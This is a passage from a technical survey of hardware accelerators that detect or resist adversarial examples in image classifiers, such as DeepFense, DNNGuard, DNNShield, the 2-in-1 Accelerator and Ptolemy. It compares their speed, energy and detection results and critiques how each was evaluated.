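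The designer fixes $n$, $l$ and $k$ in advance, so the time is the same for every image. The program subtracts the dictionary's time and memory from the user's limits before it solves for the number of latent defenders. In the example above, a dictionary check that took 1 millisecond of a 2-millisecond limit would reduce the number of latent defenders from 11 to 5.

The dictionary check also can't start until the protected model has made its prediction, because it uses the dictionary for the predicted class. A gated device therefore waits for inference and then for the dictionary check, however many DSP slices it has. The time limit in the optimisation covers only the defenders, so the designer has to allow for inference time separately.

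### The circuits

A latent defender's circuit has several processing units working in parallel, and each unit contains several processing engines that handle different inputs to a layer at the same time. After choosing $N_{PU}$, the program works out the number of engines from the available resources. This is slightly circular, because the number of engines affects $DSP_{PU}$, which the program needs to know when it chooses $N_{PU}$.

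Rouhani describes two ways to use the processing units. They can split the outputs of a layer between them, or each can process a different image. If they process several images together, the circuit can load each weight once for the whole batch. The saving could be large, because the SVHN network has at least 1.8 million weights. Eight defenders that each checked 1,400 images a second, one image at a time, would have to load about 20 billion weights a second, or 40 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Batching therefore lets the chip handle more images per second, but it is of little use to a device that has to react quickly, because a camera that takes 30 images a second needs about a quarter of a second to deliver a batch of eight.

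DeepFense compresses a latent defender's activations by principal component analysis, keeping enough directions to preserve more than 99% of the activations' energy. The compression is a matrix multiplication, $T=XW_L$, where $X$ holds the activations and each column of $W_L$ is one of the directions kept. A dense layer, in which every output depends on every input, performs the same operation. DeepFense therefore adds the compression to the defender as an extra dense layer, which the existing multipliers can compute. For MNIST, this layer reduces 500 activations to 10 and needs 5,000 weights, about 1% of the number in the network.

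The dictionary circuit mostly multiplies two lists of numbers pair by pair and adds up the products. DeepFense does the addition in a tree. With eight products, it adds four pairs at once, then two pairs, then the last pair, which takes three steps instead of the seven needed to add them one after another. The circuit reads from one array and writes the partial sums to another, then swaps the two arrays for the next step, which makes full use of the memory. The defender needs only the size of the reconstruction error, so the circuit skips the part of the usual calculation that works out how much of each pattern the reconstruction contains.

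### Speed and energy on real boards

Rouhani and colleagues implemented DeepFense on two Xilinx FPGA boards, the small Zynq-ZC702 and the larger, more expensive UltraScale-VCU108. For comparison, they ran an optimised TensorFlow version on two NVIDIA Jetson boards. The TK1 has a 192-core GPU and a four-core ARM processor, and the more powerful TX2 has a 256-core GPU and a six-core ARM processor.

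On SVHN, the UltraScale ran eight defenders in parallel at 1,400 images a second, while the TX2's ARM processor could run only one at that speed. The extra defenders raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.96 against an attacker who did not know about them. This illustrates the case for co-design well, because faster hardware improved detection at the same speed. But the test compares an expensive FPGA with a TX2 whose GPU was switched off, and a designer who bought a TX2 for this job would use the GPU.

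The energy comparison includes the GPUs and uses performance per watt (images per second divided by power consumption), with one latent defender and one input defender. The table shows the FPGAs' average advantage over each Jetson board.

| FPGA | TK1, processor only | TX2, processor only | TK1 with GPU | TX2 with GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zynq | 38× | 6.2× | 9× | 2.74× |
| UltraScale | 193× | 31.7× | 45.7× | 41.5× |

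The abstract's claim of "up to two orders of magnitude performance improvement" seems to rest on the figure of 193, which is a ratio of efficiency, not speed. That figure also comes from a comparison with the weaker Jetson board, used in the least favourable way. The Zynq's 2.74-fold advantage over the TX2 with its GPU is probably a better guide for someone choosing between cheap embedded boards.

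The figure of 41.5 looks wrong. In the other three columns, the UltraScale's advantage is about 5.1 times the Zynq's, but in the last column it is 15 times. A ratio of 5.1 would give about 14. The columns are averages over several networks, which could explain a small difference but hardly one this large. Rouhani gives the same figure in her thesis. Two digits may have been swapped, since 14.5 would fit reasonably well.

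The FPGA power figures are estimates from the synthesis tool, the software that turns the design into a circuit. Rouhani and colleagues do not explain how they obtained the figures for the Jetson boards. If those include memory and other parts of the board that the FPGA estimates omit, the comparison is biased towards the FPGAs. This bias would not overturn a ratio of 38, but it could remove much of an advantage of 2.74.

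DeepFense did less well in a later test by Gan and colleagues, who rebuilt it on their own simulated accelerator with 1, 8 and 16 defenders. With the 18-layer network ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the fastest version of Ptolemy added 89% less latency and 59% less energy than DeepFense with a single defender. Gan and colleagues describe the rebuild as a best effort, and they used DeepFense's three default sizes instead of fitting a layout to the accelerator. The result therefore reflects the time and energy needed to run a second copy of the network more than the quality of the layout program.

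### What the program maximises

The DeepFense paper does not define the objective, $DL_{robustness}$, and neither does Rouhani's thesis, which prints the same optimisation. The objective could be a measured detection rate or AUC, but the program would then need trained defenders and a set of attacks for every layout it considered. This is hard to reconcile with the "negligible overhead" that Rouhani and colleagues claim for the optimisation. In the CuRTAIL draft, the software sets the number of defenders before it trains any.

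The number of defenders is probably a proxy for robustness. Rouhani and colleagues say this number determines the trade-off between robustness and speed, and the program adds defenders when the time limit allows. The proxy is crude. On MNIST, going from four defenders to 16 barely improved protection against an informed attacker when the security parameter was 1%. Even for attackers unaware of the defence, Rouhani and colleagues say only that more defenders "eventually" increase the AUC.

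The optimisation does not account for false alarms. If the program fits in as many defenders as it can, a device with a looser time limit will raise more false alarms, because the false positive rate rises with the number of defenders. A designer could fix this by limiting the false positive rate and having the program set the security parameter too. With a limit of 7%, four defenders with a security parameter of 1% would be the best choice based on the MNIST results against an informed attacker, even on a chip with room for 16. Checking this limit would require trained defenders and normal images, but no adversarial examples.

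The optimisation also leaves out energy, although Rouhani and colleagues list it among the constraints their tool meets. Eight defenders perform roughly eight times as many operations as one, and a battery-powered camera may run short of energy long before it runs out of DSP slices. The optimisation omits DRAM traffic too, so a time estimate for one defender could be too low when eight load their weights through the same channel.

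### The missing term in the memory limit

The formula for the limit on DSP slices multiplies by the number of defenders, but the formula for block RAM does not. Neither the paper nor Rouhani's thesis explains the difference. The block RAM formula would make sense if the defenders ran one after another, since each could reuse the memory of the one before. But defenders that run in parallel have different weights and activations, so each needs its own memory.

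The omission can make the formula allow layouts that don't fit on the chip. Suppose that each processing unit in the earlier example needs 40 KB and that the chip has 400 KB of block RAM for the defenders. The printed formula requires 320 KB for 8 units per defender and 160 KB for 4, so both layouts satisfy it. If every defender needs its own memory, the five defenders in the 1-millisecond layout need 1,600 KB and the 11 in the 2-millisecond layout need 1,760 KB. The chip has room for only ten units, which is enough for one defender at 1 millisecond or two at 2 milliseconds.

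In another respect, the formula overestimates the memory needed. It allots each processing unit enough memory for all the weights of the largest layer, but units that split a layer's outputs need only their own share of the weights, and units that work on different images can share one copy. The largest layer of the MNIST network has at least 400,000 weights, or 800 KB at 16 bits each. The Zynq has only a little over half a megabyte of block RAM, so at that precision the formula would rule out even a single processing unit. Rouhani and colleagues nevertheless ran several MNIST defenders on the Zynq. Either they stored the weights in fewer bits, or their circuit divides its memory in a way the formula does not describe.

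### Where to place the defenders

A layout also includes the position of each detector. Rouhani and colleagues say that the customization unit chooses positions according to the sensitivity of the layers, but the optimisation has no variable for position. The CuRTAIL draft fills in part of the method. There, Rouhani and colleagues rank the layers by a score called the Spectral Energy Factor:

$$SEF(\theta_l)=\frac{|e_1|}{\sum_i|e_i|}$$

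Here $\theta_l$ is the matrix of weights in layer $l$, the $e_i$ are its eigenvalues and $e_1$ is the largest. Eigenvalues describe how strongly a matrix stretches its input in different directions. A layer with eigenvalues 8, 1 and 1 scores 0.8, and one with eigenvalues 4, 3 and 3 scores 0.4. The idea is that an attacker's small change to the image grows as it passes through the network, and grows most when it lines up with the direction a layer stretches most.

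The score is a questionable measure of this growth because it reflects whether a layer stretches its input mainly in one direction, not how much the layer stretches it. A layer with eigenvalues 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 also scores 0.8, but it shrinks every change that passes through it.

The experiments barely test the ranking. Rouhani and colleagues put the latent defender at the second-to-last layer in the draft's main detection tests, and the speed measurements for DeepFense on the Zynq use the same position.

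The public code does not answer these questions. Rouhani and colleagues released an MNIST example, mostly as compiled Python files, with functions to train the defenders and attack them. The user sets the number of defenders by hand, and the training function places them all at the second-to-last layer. The documentation lists neither the layout optimiser nor any FPGA designs, so anyone fitting DeepFense to a new chip has to write their own optimiser and decide how to measure robustness.

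## DNNGuard and DNNShield, accelerators built to run a defence

DeepFense fits its detectors into the space left on a chip, while three later designs change the chip itself. DNNGuard (2020) runs a detection network beside the protected model and reallocates hardware between the two as they run. DNNShield (2022) re-runs the protected model with some weights removed instead of using a second network. The 2-in-1 Accelerator (2021) varies the model's numerical precision at random so that attacks fail more often, but it does not detect them.

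### DNNGuard: two networks on one chip

In *DNNGuard*, Wang, Hou and colleagues combined NVDLA, an open accelerator design from NVIDIA, with a RISC-V processor core on one chip. The accelerator runs both networks at once, which avoids the need for a second accelerator and the delay of running the networks in turn. The processor core handles the parts of a detection method that are not neural network layers.

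The accelerator is elastic: it can reassign its processing elements, the small circuits that multiply and add. In an invented example, a chip has 128 elements, and the protected model takes 10 milliseconds on 96 of them. A light detection network takes 5 milliseconds on the other 32, and a heavy one takes 15.

| Detection network | Both finished, fixed split | Both finished, elastic split | Speedup |
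|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 10 ms | 8.75 ms | 1.14 |
| Heavy | 15 ms | 11.25 ms | 1.33 |

With a fixed split, the light detector's 32 elements are idle half the time, and the model's 96 elements are idle for the last 5 milliseconds when the detector is heavy. An elastic chip gives the idle elements to whichever network still has work, although real layers never divide quite this evenly.

According to a university lab's notes on *DNNGuard*, a switch at the input of each processing element selects one network's activations and weights, and a switch at the output selects the running total that receives the result. The on-chip memory consists of many small banks, which the chip groups into input, output and weight buffers for each network and regroups as the networks' needs change.

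Sharing the memory also saves copying. Some detection networks take the protected model's activations as input, and in DNNGuard they can read these activations from the bank where the model wrote them. Each bank has status registers that show whether it is empty or full and whether a write or read is complete. The detection network waits until the model has finished writing, and the model can overwrite the bank once the detection network has finished reading.

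Wang and colleagues want the detection network to finish first, so that its result is ready before the device acts on the prediction. In the example with the heavy detector, the chip could assign the detector 48 elements instead of 32. The detector would then finish at 10 milliseconds and the model at 11.25. A detector that reads the model's last layers can't finish this early.

DNNGuard adds three groups of instructions, for configuration, data and control. A scheduler reads them, assigns processing elements and memory banks to each network, and monitors the status registers. When a detection method needs the processor core, the accelerator places a request in a queue, and the core returns its result to the scheduler. The compiler decides in advance how to divide the hardware. It tries different numbers of processing elements, finds a suitable buffer size for each, and estimates the running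 time in a simulator. This search has a clearer objective than DeepFense's because it minimises running time and leaves robustness to whoever picks the detector.

Wang and colleagues tested six protected models with three typical detection networks. Their baseline was a large and a small NVDLA, one for each network, with the same total number of processing elements and amount of memory as DNNGuard. DNNGuard was 1.42 times as fast on average. According to the lab's notes, flexible allocation improved performance by 18.4% and better data communication improved it by 32.1%. If these gains were independent, they would multiply to a speedup of 1.56, which is more than the measured 1.42, so they probably overlap. The added management circuits account for about 9.9% of the power.

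The baseline is fair, but it already runs two networks in parallel. The figure of 1.42 therefore shows the benefit of flexible sharing, but does not show how much slower a protected device is than an unprotected one. It also does not measure security, because DNNGuard catches only as many attacks as the detection network the designer loads onto it.

Elastic sharing also has limits. The processing elements were almost fully used when the chip had 64 to 256 of them, but speed did not rise in proportion as their number grew to 2,048. DRAM bandwidth limited the benefit of larger buffers. AlexNet and VGG16, two older image classifiers with very large dense layers, were the most sensitive to this bandwidth.

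*GERALT* (Chen and Ray, 2023) instead reduces the total computation. It starts from Feature Squeezing, a method that classifies an image and simplified copies of it, and flags the image if the predictions differ too much. GERALT does this with three small detection networks. It then passes activations from the middle of one of them to the last layers of the main classifier, which skips its own early layers. On traffic signs, the combined network was 94.7% accurate, against 93.6% for the original classifier, and caught 94.8% of DeepFool images. It ran more than three times as fast as standard accelerator designs. However, an attacker who distorts the activations of the shared early layers might mislead both the detector and the classifier, and DeepFool is not designed to do this.

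*A Hybrid Sparse-dense Defensive DNN Accelerator Architecture against Adversarial Example Attacks* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) extends DNNGuard to sparse networks, which have many weights equal to zero. The new version, sDNNGuard, can run a sparse network beside a dense one. For the weights (0, 0, 5, 0, 0, 0, −2, 0), a sparse accelerator stores only the 5 and the −2 with their positions, and does two multiplications instead of eight. The processor core converts weights and activations into this format. Sparsity should help most where DRAM bandwidth is the bottleneck, but the average speedup over existing accelerators is again 1.42, which doesn't show how much of the gain comes from sparsity.

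### DNNShield: running the model again with fewer weights

A detection network needs its own weights, which add overhead. Gan and colleagues avoid most of this overhead by analysing the protected model's activations, and *DNNShield* (Samavatian, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) avoids it by reusing the protected model's weights.

Like DeepFense, DNNShield assumes that adversarial examples lie in regions where normal images rarely do. These regions tend to be small, so slightly disturbing the model is more likely to change its answer for an adversarial image than for a normal one. Earlier defences detected adversarial images this way, using a fixed amount of disturbance. But an attacker can create examples that the model misclassifies with high confidence, and these withstand small disturbances. On VGG16, fixed error rates below 50% caught very few adversarial images, while a rate of 100% caught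 most of them but also flagged 80% of normal images.

DNNShield disturbs the model more when the model is more confident. It measures confidence as the number of standard deviations by which the highest class score exceeds the average score. The procedure is as follows:

1. The device runs the full model and records its output probabilities and confidence.
2. It sets a maximum removal rate, which is higher for more confident predictions.
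3. For each filter (a group of weights that responds to one pattern), it draws a random rate between zero and the maximum and removes that share of the weights, smallest first. A table prepared in advance gives the cut-off for each rate, so the device doesn't have to sort the weights.
4. It runs the thinned model and adds up the absolute differences between the new probabilities and the original ones. The total is between 0 and 2.
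5. If the total is very low, the device accepts the image, and if it is very high, the device flags it. This settles more than 80% of images.
6. Otherwise, the device repeats steps 3 and 4 with new random rates, averages the totals and compares the average with a second pair of thresholds that are closer together. After four or eight thinned runs, depending on the setting, it accepts any image that it still can't classify.

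Suppose the outer thresholds are 0.3 and 1.2 and the inner ones are 0.6 and 0.9. A normal image's probabilities change from (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) to (0.85, 0.12, 0.03), a total change of 0.10, which is below 0.3, so the device accepts it. An adversarial image's probabilities change from (0.95, 0.03, 0.02) to (0.30, 0.65, 0.05), a total change of 1.30, which is above 1.2, so the device flags it. A third image scores 0.8, which is inconclusive, so the device runs it again. The second run scores 1.2, which brings the average to 1.0. This is above the inner threshold of 0.9, so the device flags the image.

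DNNShield has to remove the smallest weights first. When Samavatian and colleagues removed weights purely at random, the false positive rate exceeded 90%, because this sometimes removed large weights that were important to the model. DNNShield is therefore less random than its description suggests. An attacker who has the model knows the order in which each filter loses its weights and is uncertain only about how many are removed.

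The main tests used ImageNet photographs and several versions of two strong attacks, Carlini and Wagner's and a related one called EAD.

| Defence | VGG16, detected | VGG16, false positives | ResNet50, detected | ResNet50, false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNNShield | 86% | 6% | 88% | 6% |
| Feature Squeezing | 55% | 6% | 79% | 3% |
| Approximate multiplier, fixed error | 36% | 29% | 15% | 19% |

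The VGG16 comparison is fairer because DNNShield and Feature Squeezing have the same false positive rate there. The difference in detection comes mostly from high-confidence attacks. In one of these, DNNShield detected 93% of the images, while Feature Squeezing detected 4%. DNNShield's detection rate on VGG16 ranged from 67% to 100% across attacks. The unweighted averages of these rates are 90% for VGG16 and 94% for ResNet50, so the published averages probably give more weight to the harder attacks.

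### What the extra runs cost

Samavatian and colleagues built DNNShield into CHaiDNN, an open-source accelerator from Xilinx, on an embedded FPGA. When a filter has lost some of its weights, a selector in front of each multiplier skips to an input that a remaining weight needs. The software groups filters with similar numbers of remaining weights so they finish at about the same time.

| Platform | Relative latency |
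|---|---|
| DNNShield accelerator, ResNet50 | 1.53 |
| DNNShield accelerator, VGG16 | 2 |
| Ordinary processor, software only | 2.43 to 4.47 |
| GPU, software only | 15 to 25 |

The GPU comparison probably overstates the accelerator's advantage. The GPU spent most of its extra time generating random numbers for every filter, using a function that Samavatian and colleagues say does not appear to be optimised. Better GPU code might close much of the gap. A more informative comparison is with the same FPGA design without the circuits for skipping removed weights. Those circuits reduced the overhead by 15% to 30%.

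The circuits need no extra DSP slices and only about 1% more of the FPGA's other resources, and they raise total power from 6.29 to 6.55 watts. But the device draws that power for longer. If power stays the same during the thinned runs, each image takes about 1.6 times as much energy on ResNet50 and 2.1 times on VGG16. The reported latencies are also averages. Fewer than 10% of normal images need more than two thinned runs, but a gated device with a strict deadline has to allow for the maximum of four or eight.

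### An attacker who knows about DNNShield

Samavatian and colleagues also attacked their own defence by changing an image until the model's output resembled its output for a normal image of the target class. The parameter $\beta$ sets how much this resemblance matters relative to keeping the change small.

| $\beta$ | VGG16, attack fools the model | VGG16, DNNShield detects | ResNet50, attack fools the model | ResNet50, DNNShield detects |
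|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 95% | 100% | 84% |
| 0.1 | 58% | 81% | 31% | 39% |

Only 31% of the attacks in the last row fooled the model at all, so the 39% there makes the defence look weaker than it is. About 19% of attempts both fooled ResNet50 and escaped detection, compared with 16% in the row above. The strongest setting also required four to six times as much distortion, which left visible marks. Those marks are little help with an unattended camera, because nobody is looking at the images.

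The attack imitates the full model's output for a normal image, but DNNShield measures how much the output shifts when weights are missing. An attack that directly minimised this shift would be a harder test.

### The 2-in-1 Accelerator: random precision

In *2-in-1 Accelerator*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) object to all detectors because any added network or module takes energy, time and chip area. Their accelerator runs the protected model once per image, at a precision chosen at random from 4 to 16 bits. It does not detect attacks, so the measure of its success is robust accuracy, the share of attacked images that the model still classifies correctly.

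Changing the precision changes how values are rounded. On a scale from 0 to 1, a weight of 0.37 becomes 0.400 with 4 bits, 0.355 with 5 and 0.369 with 8. Fu and colleagues found that an adversarial example made at one precision often failed at another, and they suggest that the rounding differences mask the attacker's small changes. To strengthen the effect, they pick a random precision at each training step, generate adversarial examples at that precision and train the model on them. The model keeps separate normalisation statistics for each precision.

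The results below are for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. Both versions trained on adversarial examples, but only one switches precision.

| Attack | Robust accuracy, fixed precision | Robust accuracy, random precision |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, a multi-step attack similar to BIM | 51.2% | 65.2% |
| Bandits, which doesn't use gradients | 59.8% | 71.8% |
| PGD against the average of all precisions | 51.2% | 60.1% |
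| AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks | 47.2% | 54.6% |

Accuracy on normal images stayed at about 82%. On a larger network, it fell from 85.3% to 81.5%, a noticeable loss for a device that is rarely attacked.

An accelerator that supports many precisions normally spends much of its area on shifting and adding partial results. To multiply 8-bit numbers with 4-bit circuits, the chip splits each number into a high and a low half, $a_i=16a_i^H+a_i^L$. The sum of many products is then

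$$\sum_i a_ib_i=256\sum_i a_i^Hb_i^H+16\sum_i\left(a_i^Hb_i^L+a_i^Lb_i^H\right)+\sum_i a_i^Lb_i^L$$

In binary, multiplying by 16 or 256 only requires a shift. *2-in-1 Accelerator* adds the partial products before shifting the totals, so it needs four shifters for a whole group instead of four for every product. Shifting and adding take up 39.7% of the area of its multiply-and-add units, compared with 67% in Bit Fusion, an earlier design. A search program also chooses how to order and divide each layer's work. It keeps the best 30% of candidate arrangements, combines and alters them, and repeats.

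In simulation, the accelerator handled 1.41 to 2.88 times as many images per second as Bit Fusion and was 1.91 to 7.58 times as energy-efficient. Fu and colleagues also report 6.4 to 36.5 times the throughput of DNNGuard, after allowing for chip area. Much of the advantage over DNNGuard comes from running one low-precision network instead of two networks. The DNNGuard figures come from its own paper.

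In their comparison, choosing from precisions of 4 to 16 bits instead of 4 to 8 roughly halves the throughput on all three networks tested. Processing time also varies at random from image to image, so a designer with a fixed deadline has to plan for 16 bits every time.

### Whether randomness survives averaging

An attacker can't know which random choice the device will make, but can look for an image that works against most of the possible choices. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) advises evaluators to do this by averaging over several random choices at each step of the attack. It also recommends testing with the randomness switched off. If the attack still fails, it is probably faulty.

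Samavatian and colleagues tried adding random, confidence-dependent noise at each step of the attack, but it never found a successful image. Adding fixed noise didn't work against DNNShield either. They take this as evidence of robustness, but they don't report how many random choices they averaged at each step, or any attack on a version of DNNShield with its randomness frozen. The attack could therefore have failed because it was weak.

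Averaging lowered the 2-in-1 Accelerator's robust accuracy from 65.2% to 60.1%, still well above the fixed-precision model's 51.2%. AutoAttack lowered it more, to 54.6%, even though Fu and colleagues did not adapt it to the switching. An attack designed around the defence should do better than a generic one, so the averaged attack was probably not the strongest available.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, explain how an attack on the average of several networks can fail against a device that chooses between them at random, even when a successful attack exists. Suppose an attacker may move an image a distance of at most 1. Network A fails if the image moves more than 0.8 to the right, and network B fails if it moves more than 0.8 upwards. An attack on their average moves the image diagonally, about 0.71 in each direction, and fools neither.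 Moving it 1 to the right instead fools network A, which the device uses half the time.

Their own attack, ARC, targets the networks one at a time and keeps each change that doesn't improve the device's average accuracy. On CIFAR-10, random pairs of networks had looked about 15 percentage points more robust than a single adversarially trained network under the averaged attack, but they were less robust than it under ARC. Fu and colleagues' averaged test has much the same form, so 60.1% could be too optimistic as well. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) works out conditions under which random ensembles can still help and proposes a way to train them.

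Random precision is also weak against high-confidence attacks. When Samavatian and colleagues rebuilt the 2-in-1 defence on VGG16 and ResNet50, it corrected fewer than 20% of the most confident adversarial examples. They were testing a rival to their own system, but the result fits their general finding that small disturbances don't correct confident errors.

Attackers who can try again may not need to average. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, point out that a random defence that classifies an image correctly with probability $p$ does so $N$ times in a row with probability $p^N$. Suppose an altered road sign fools a model at two of the 13 precisions from 4 to 16 bits. A single frame then has a 15% chance of fooling the model, but ten frames have an 81% chance of fooling it at least once. A device that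 requires several frames to agree would be safer but slower to respond.

Lucas and colleagues also fixed the random choices in three defences that add noise to images. Two kept essentially all their robustness. The third's robustness fell from 88% to 67% with one fixed noise pattern, but recovered fully when the defence alternated between three patterns. Most of the protection came from the processing around the noise, and unpredictability added little.

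The same experiment would be informative for DNNShield. If a few fixed sets of removed weights worked as well as random ones, the device could prepare them in advance and skip the random number generation that made the GPU version so slow. Fixed choices would help the 2-in-1 Accelerator less, because it runs each image at only one precision, and an attacker who knew that precision could target it directly.

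## Ptolemy and detection from activation paths

DNNGuard detects attacks with a second network, and DNNShield detects them with extra runs of the protected model. Ptolemy instead uses the products that the protected model calculates on the way to its answer. It finds the neurons that contributed most to the answer and checks whether the same neurons usually produce that answer. Gan and colleagues borrowed the idea from software engineering, where programmers trace the "hot paths" that a program follows most often. A normal photograph of a stop sign should reach the answer "stop sign" through familiar neurons, while an altered photograph of something else probably reaches it through different ones.

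### Important neurons

In its basic form, Ptolemy starts from the output neuron for the predicted class and works backwards. That neuron's value is a sum of activations multiplied by weights, and Gan and colleagues call each product a partial sum. Ptolemy adds the partial sums from largest to smallest until the total reaches a fraction $\theta$ of the neuron's value. The neurons that supplied the partial sums in this total are the important neurons in the previous layer.

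In their conference slides, Gan and colleagues work through a layer with five inputs and three outputs. The outputs are 0.06, 0.46 and 0.44, and the important one is 0.46. Its partial sums are as follows:

| Input neuron | Activation | Weight | Partial sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.21 |

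With $\theta=0.6$, the selected partial sums must add up to at least 0.6 × 0.46 = 0.276. The largest, 0.21, is too small, but adding 0.09 gives 0.30, so neurons 5 and 4 are important. Neuron 5 has the smallest activation but contributes the most because its weight is so large. A $\theta$ of 0.1 would select only neuron 5, and a $\theta$ of 0.9 would select every neuron except 3.

Ptolemy then repeats the procedure for each important neuron it has found, layer by layer, until it reaches the input. In a convolutional layer, each output depends only on a small patch of the layer's input, called its receptive field, so Ptolemy ranks only the partial sums from that patch.

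### From neurons to a score

The important neurons in all the layers form the image's activation path. Ptolemy stores the path as a bit string, with a 1 for each important neuron and a 0 for every other neuron.

Before deployment, the designer extracts the paths of training images that the model classifies correctly. The class path $P_c$ has a 1 wherever the path of at least one of these images from class $c$ has a 1. Gan and colleagues found that class paths stopped growing much after about 100 images and never filled up with 1s. To include a new image later, the designer only has to add the 1s in its path to the existing class path.

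When the device processes an image $x$ and predicts class $c$, Ptolemy calculates the similarity

$$S=\frac{\|P(x)\ \&\ P_c\|_1}{\|P(x)\|_1}$$

where $P(x)$ is the image's path, & keeps the 1s that both paths share, and $\|\cdot\|_1$ counts the 1s. $S$ is therefore the share of the image's important neurons that belong to the class path.

Suppose two training images of a class have the paths 110010 and 100110, so the class path is 110110. A new image has the path 100011. Two of its three 1s are in the class path, so $S$ is 0.67. An image with the path 100000 would score 1, the maximum, although its path includes only one of the four neurons in the class path, because $S$ falls below 1 only when a path includes neurons outside the class path.

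A random forest, a set of decision trees that vote, uses the similarity to decide whether an image is adversarial. Ptolemy's forest has 100 trees and needs about 2,000 operations per image, which a microcontroller can do in microseconds. Training the forest requires labelled examples of both normal and adversarial images. Gan and colleagues do not specify which attacks produced the adversarial images, which makes it harder to judge how well the forest would handle a new attack.

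The method works only if different classes have different paths. The average similarity between the paths of ten ImageNet classes was 36% for the eight-layer AlexNet, compared with 61% for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. Gan and colleagues attribute the difference to the datasets, since CIFAR-10 has only ten classes and some are much alike. *Improving Fault Tolerance of Computing Systems for Autonomous Machines* (Gan, 2023) gives the full grid of similarities, which fits this explanation. If the grid follows CIFAR-10's usual class order, cats and dogs are the most similar pair, at 65%.

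### Why the basic version is too slow

An accelerator normally adds each product to a running total, then discards the product. The basic version of Ptolemy has to keep every product until inference finishes, because it can identify the important neurons only after the prediction is made. The small layer above has 15 products for three outputs. In real networks, storing every product takes 9 to 420 times as much memory as inference, far more than fits on the chip.

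The extra arithmetic is modest by comparison. Generally, fewer than 5% of neurons are important, even with $\theta=0.9$, so Ptolemy sorts only a small part of the products. On AlexNet this adds up to 30% more operations. But sorting is much harder to parallelise than multiplication, which an accelerator can do thousands of times at once. In software, Gan and colleagues measured overheads of 15.4 times the inference time on AlexNet and 50.7 times on the 50-layer ResNet50.

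### Three settings for the programmer

Ptolemy lets a programmer give up some accuracy for speed by changing the direction of extraction, the type of threshold and the choice of layers.

Extraction can also run forwards instead of backwards. As soon as the accelerator finishes a layer, Ptolemy selects the neurons with the largest activations, without waiting for the prediction. Extraction for one layer can then overlap with inference for the next. However, the neurons with the largest activations may not contribute the most to the output. In the example above, a forward version that selected activations over 0.35 would pick neurons 2 and 4, which together supply 37% of the output, but miss neuron 5, which supplies 46%.

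The threshold can be absolute instead of cumulative. The cumulative threshold described above, the fraction $\theta$, requires sorting. An absolute threshold is a fixed number $\phi$, and every partial sum above it marks an important neuron, so the hardware keeps only one bit per product. With $\phi=0.085$, this again selects neurons 4 and 5 in the example. If a darker image halved all the activations, only neuron 5 would pass, but a cumulative threshold would still select both.

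Finally, the programmer can skip the early layers, which often influence the answer less than the later ones. This reduces the work in either direction.

The direction applies to the whole network, but the programmer sets the threshold type separately for each layer. In one of the paper's examples, a short Python program extracts only the last three layers, using absolute thresholds for two of them and a cumulative threshold for the last.

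Unlike DeepFense, which has a program to choose its layout, Ptolemy leaves the choice to a person. The three settings allow about 1,000 combinations for an eight-layer network and about a million for 18 layers, not counting the choice of values for $\theta$ and $\phi$. Each combination also needs its own class paths, because the designer has to extract them in the same way as the device will. In the instructions for their code, Gan and colleagues warn that generating class paths usually takes a long time. Trying many combinations would therefore be slow, and they tested only a few. An optimiser would also have to generate class paths for each combination it tested, but it could first rule out combinations that would run too slowly.

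### The compiler and the circuits

The programmer describes inference and extraction as separate steps, and Ptolemy's compiler rearranges them. For forward extraction in a network with $L$ layers, the change is small:

```
As written                 After compiling

for j = 1 to L             infer layer 1
    infer layer j          for j = 1 to L-1
    extract layer j            infer layer j+1 and extract layer j
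                           extract layer L
```

The compiler does something similar within a layer when the threshold is cumulative. While the hardware adds up the sorted products for one important neuron, it sorts the products for the next one.

For backward extraction with a cumulative threshold, the compiler also saves memory by having the accelerator discard all the products during inference and recalculate only those that feed important neurons, which are fewer than 5% of the total. AlexNet then needs 12.8 MB of extra DRAM, ResNet18 needs 17.6 MB, and the much larger VGG19 needs 148 MB. Absolute thresholds need an eighth as much, but even AlexNet's 1.6 MB is several times the total memory of a typical microcontroller, so Ptolemy suits larger devices.

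Recalculation uses only one of the 20 rows of multipliers, so repeating 5% of the multiplications would take about as long as the original inference.

Gan and colleagues put the extra DRAM traffic below 0.1%, which seems too low. Writing 1.6 MB and reading it back moves 3.2 MB. AlexNet has about 61 million weights, which take up 122 MB at 16 bits each. If the chip loaded each weight once, the extra traffic would be closer to 3%.

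The compiler translates the program into a special instruction set. Its instructions include one that runs a layer and others that sort a list of products, add them until they reach the threshold, write the bits of the path or classify the result. The longest detection program has about 30 instructions and takes up less than 100 bytes. An ordinary microcontroller, which many such chips already include, reads the instructions and runs the random forest.

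The new circuits increase the accelerator's area by 5.2%, or 0.08 square millimetres in a 15-nanometre process. Extra memory accounts for 3.9%, the comparators beside the multipliers account for 0.4%, and the remaining 0.9% is mainly for sorting and building paths. To sort a long list, the hardware splits it into short pieces, sorts them separately and merges the results. The fastest design merged 16 pieces at once and took 12.3 times as long as inference, while designs that merged fewer took up to 31 times as long as inference. Adding more sorting units barely helped, because memory access limited their speed.

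### What each version costs

The paper uses "overhead" for both total and added time. Figures such as "12.3×" are totals, with inference alone counted as 1. The charts in Gan's thesis confirm this because their axes start at 1. The headline figure of 2.1% is added time. The table gives relative latency and relative energy, so 1 means no added latency or energy. All the figures come from simulation.

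| Version | Latency, AlexNet | Energy, AlexNet | Latency, ResNet18 | Energy, ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward, cumulative | 12.3 | 7.7 | 195.4 | 105.9 |
| Hybrid: absolute in the first half, cumulative in the second | 1.7 | 1.4 | 47.3 | 36.1 |
| Backward, absolute | 1.2 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Forward, absolute | 1.02 | 1.16 | 2.1 | about 2 |

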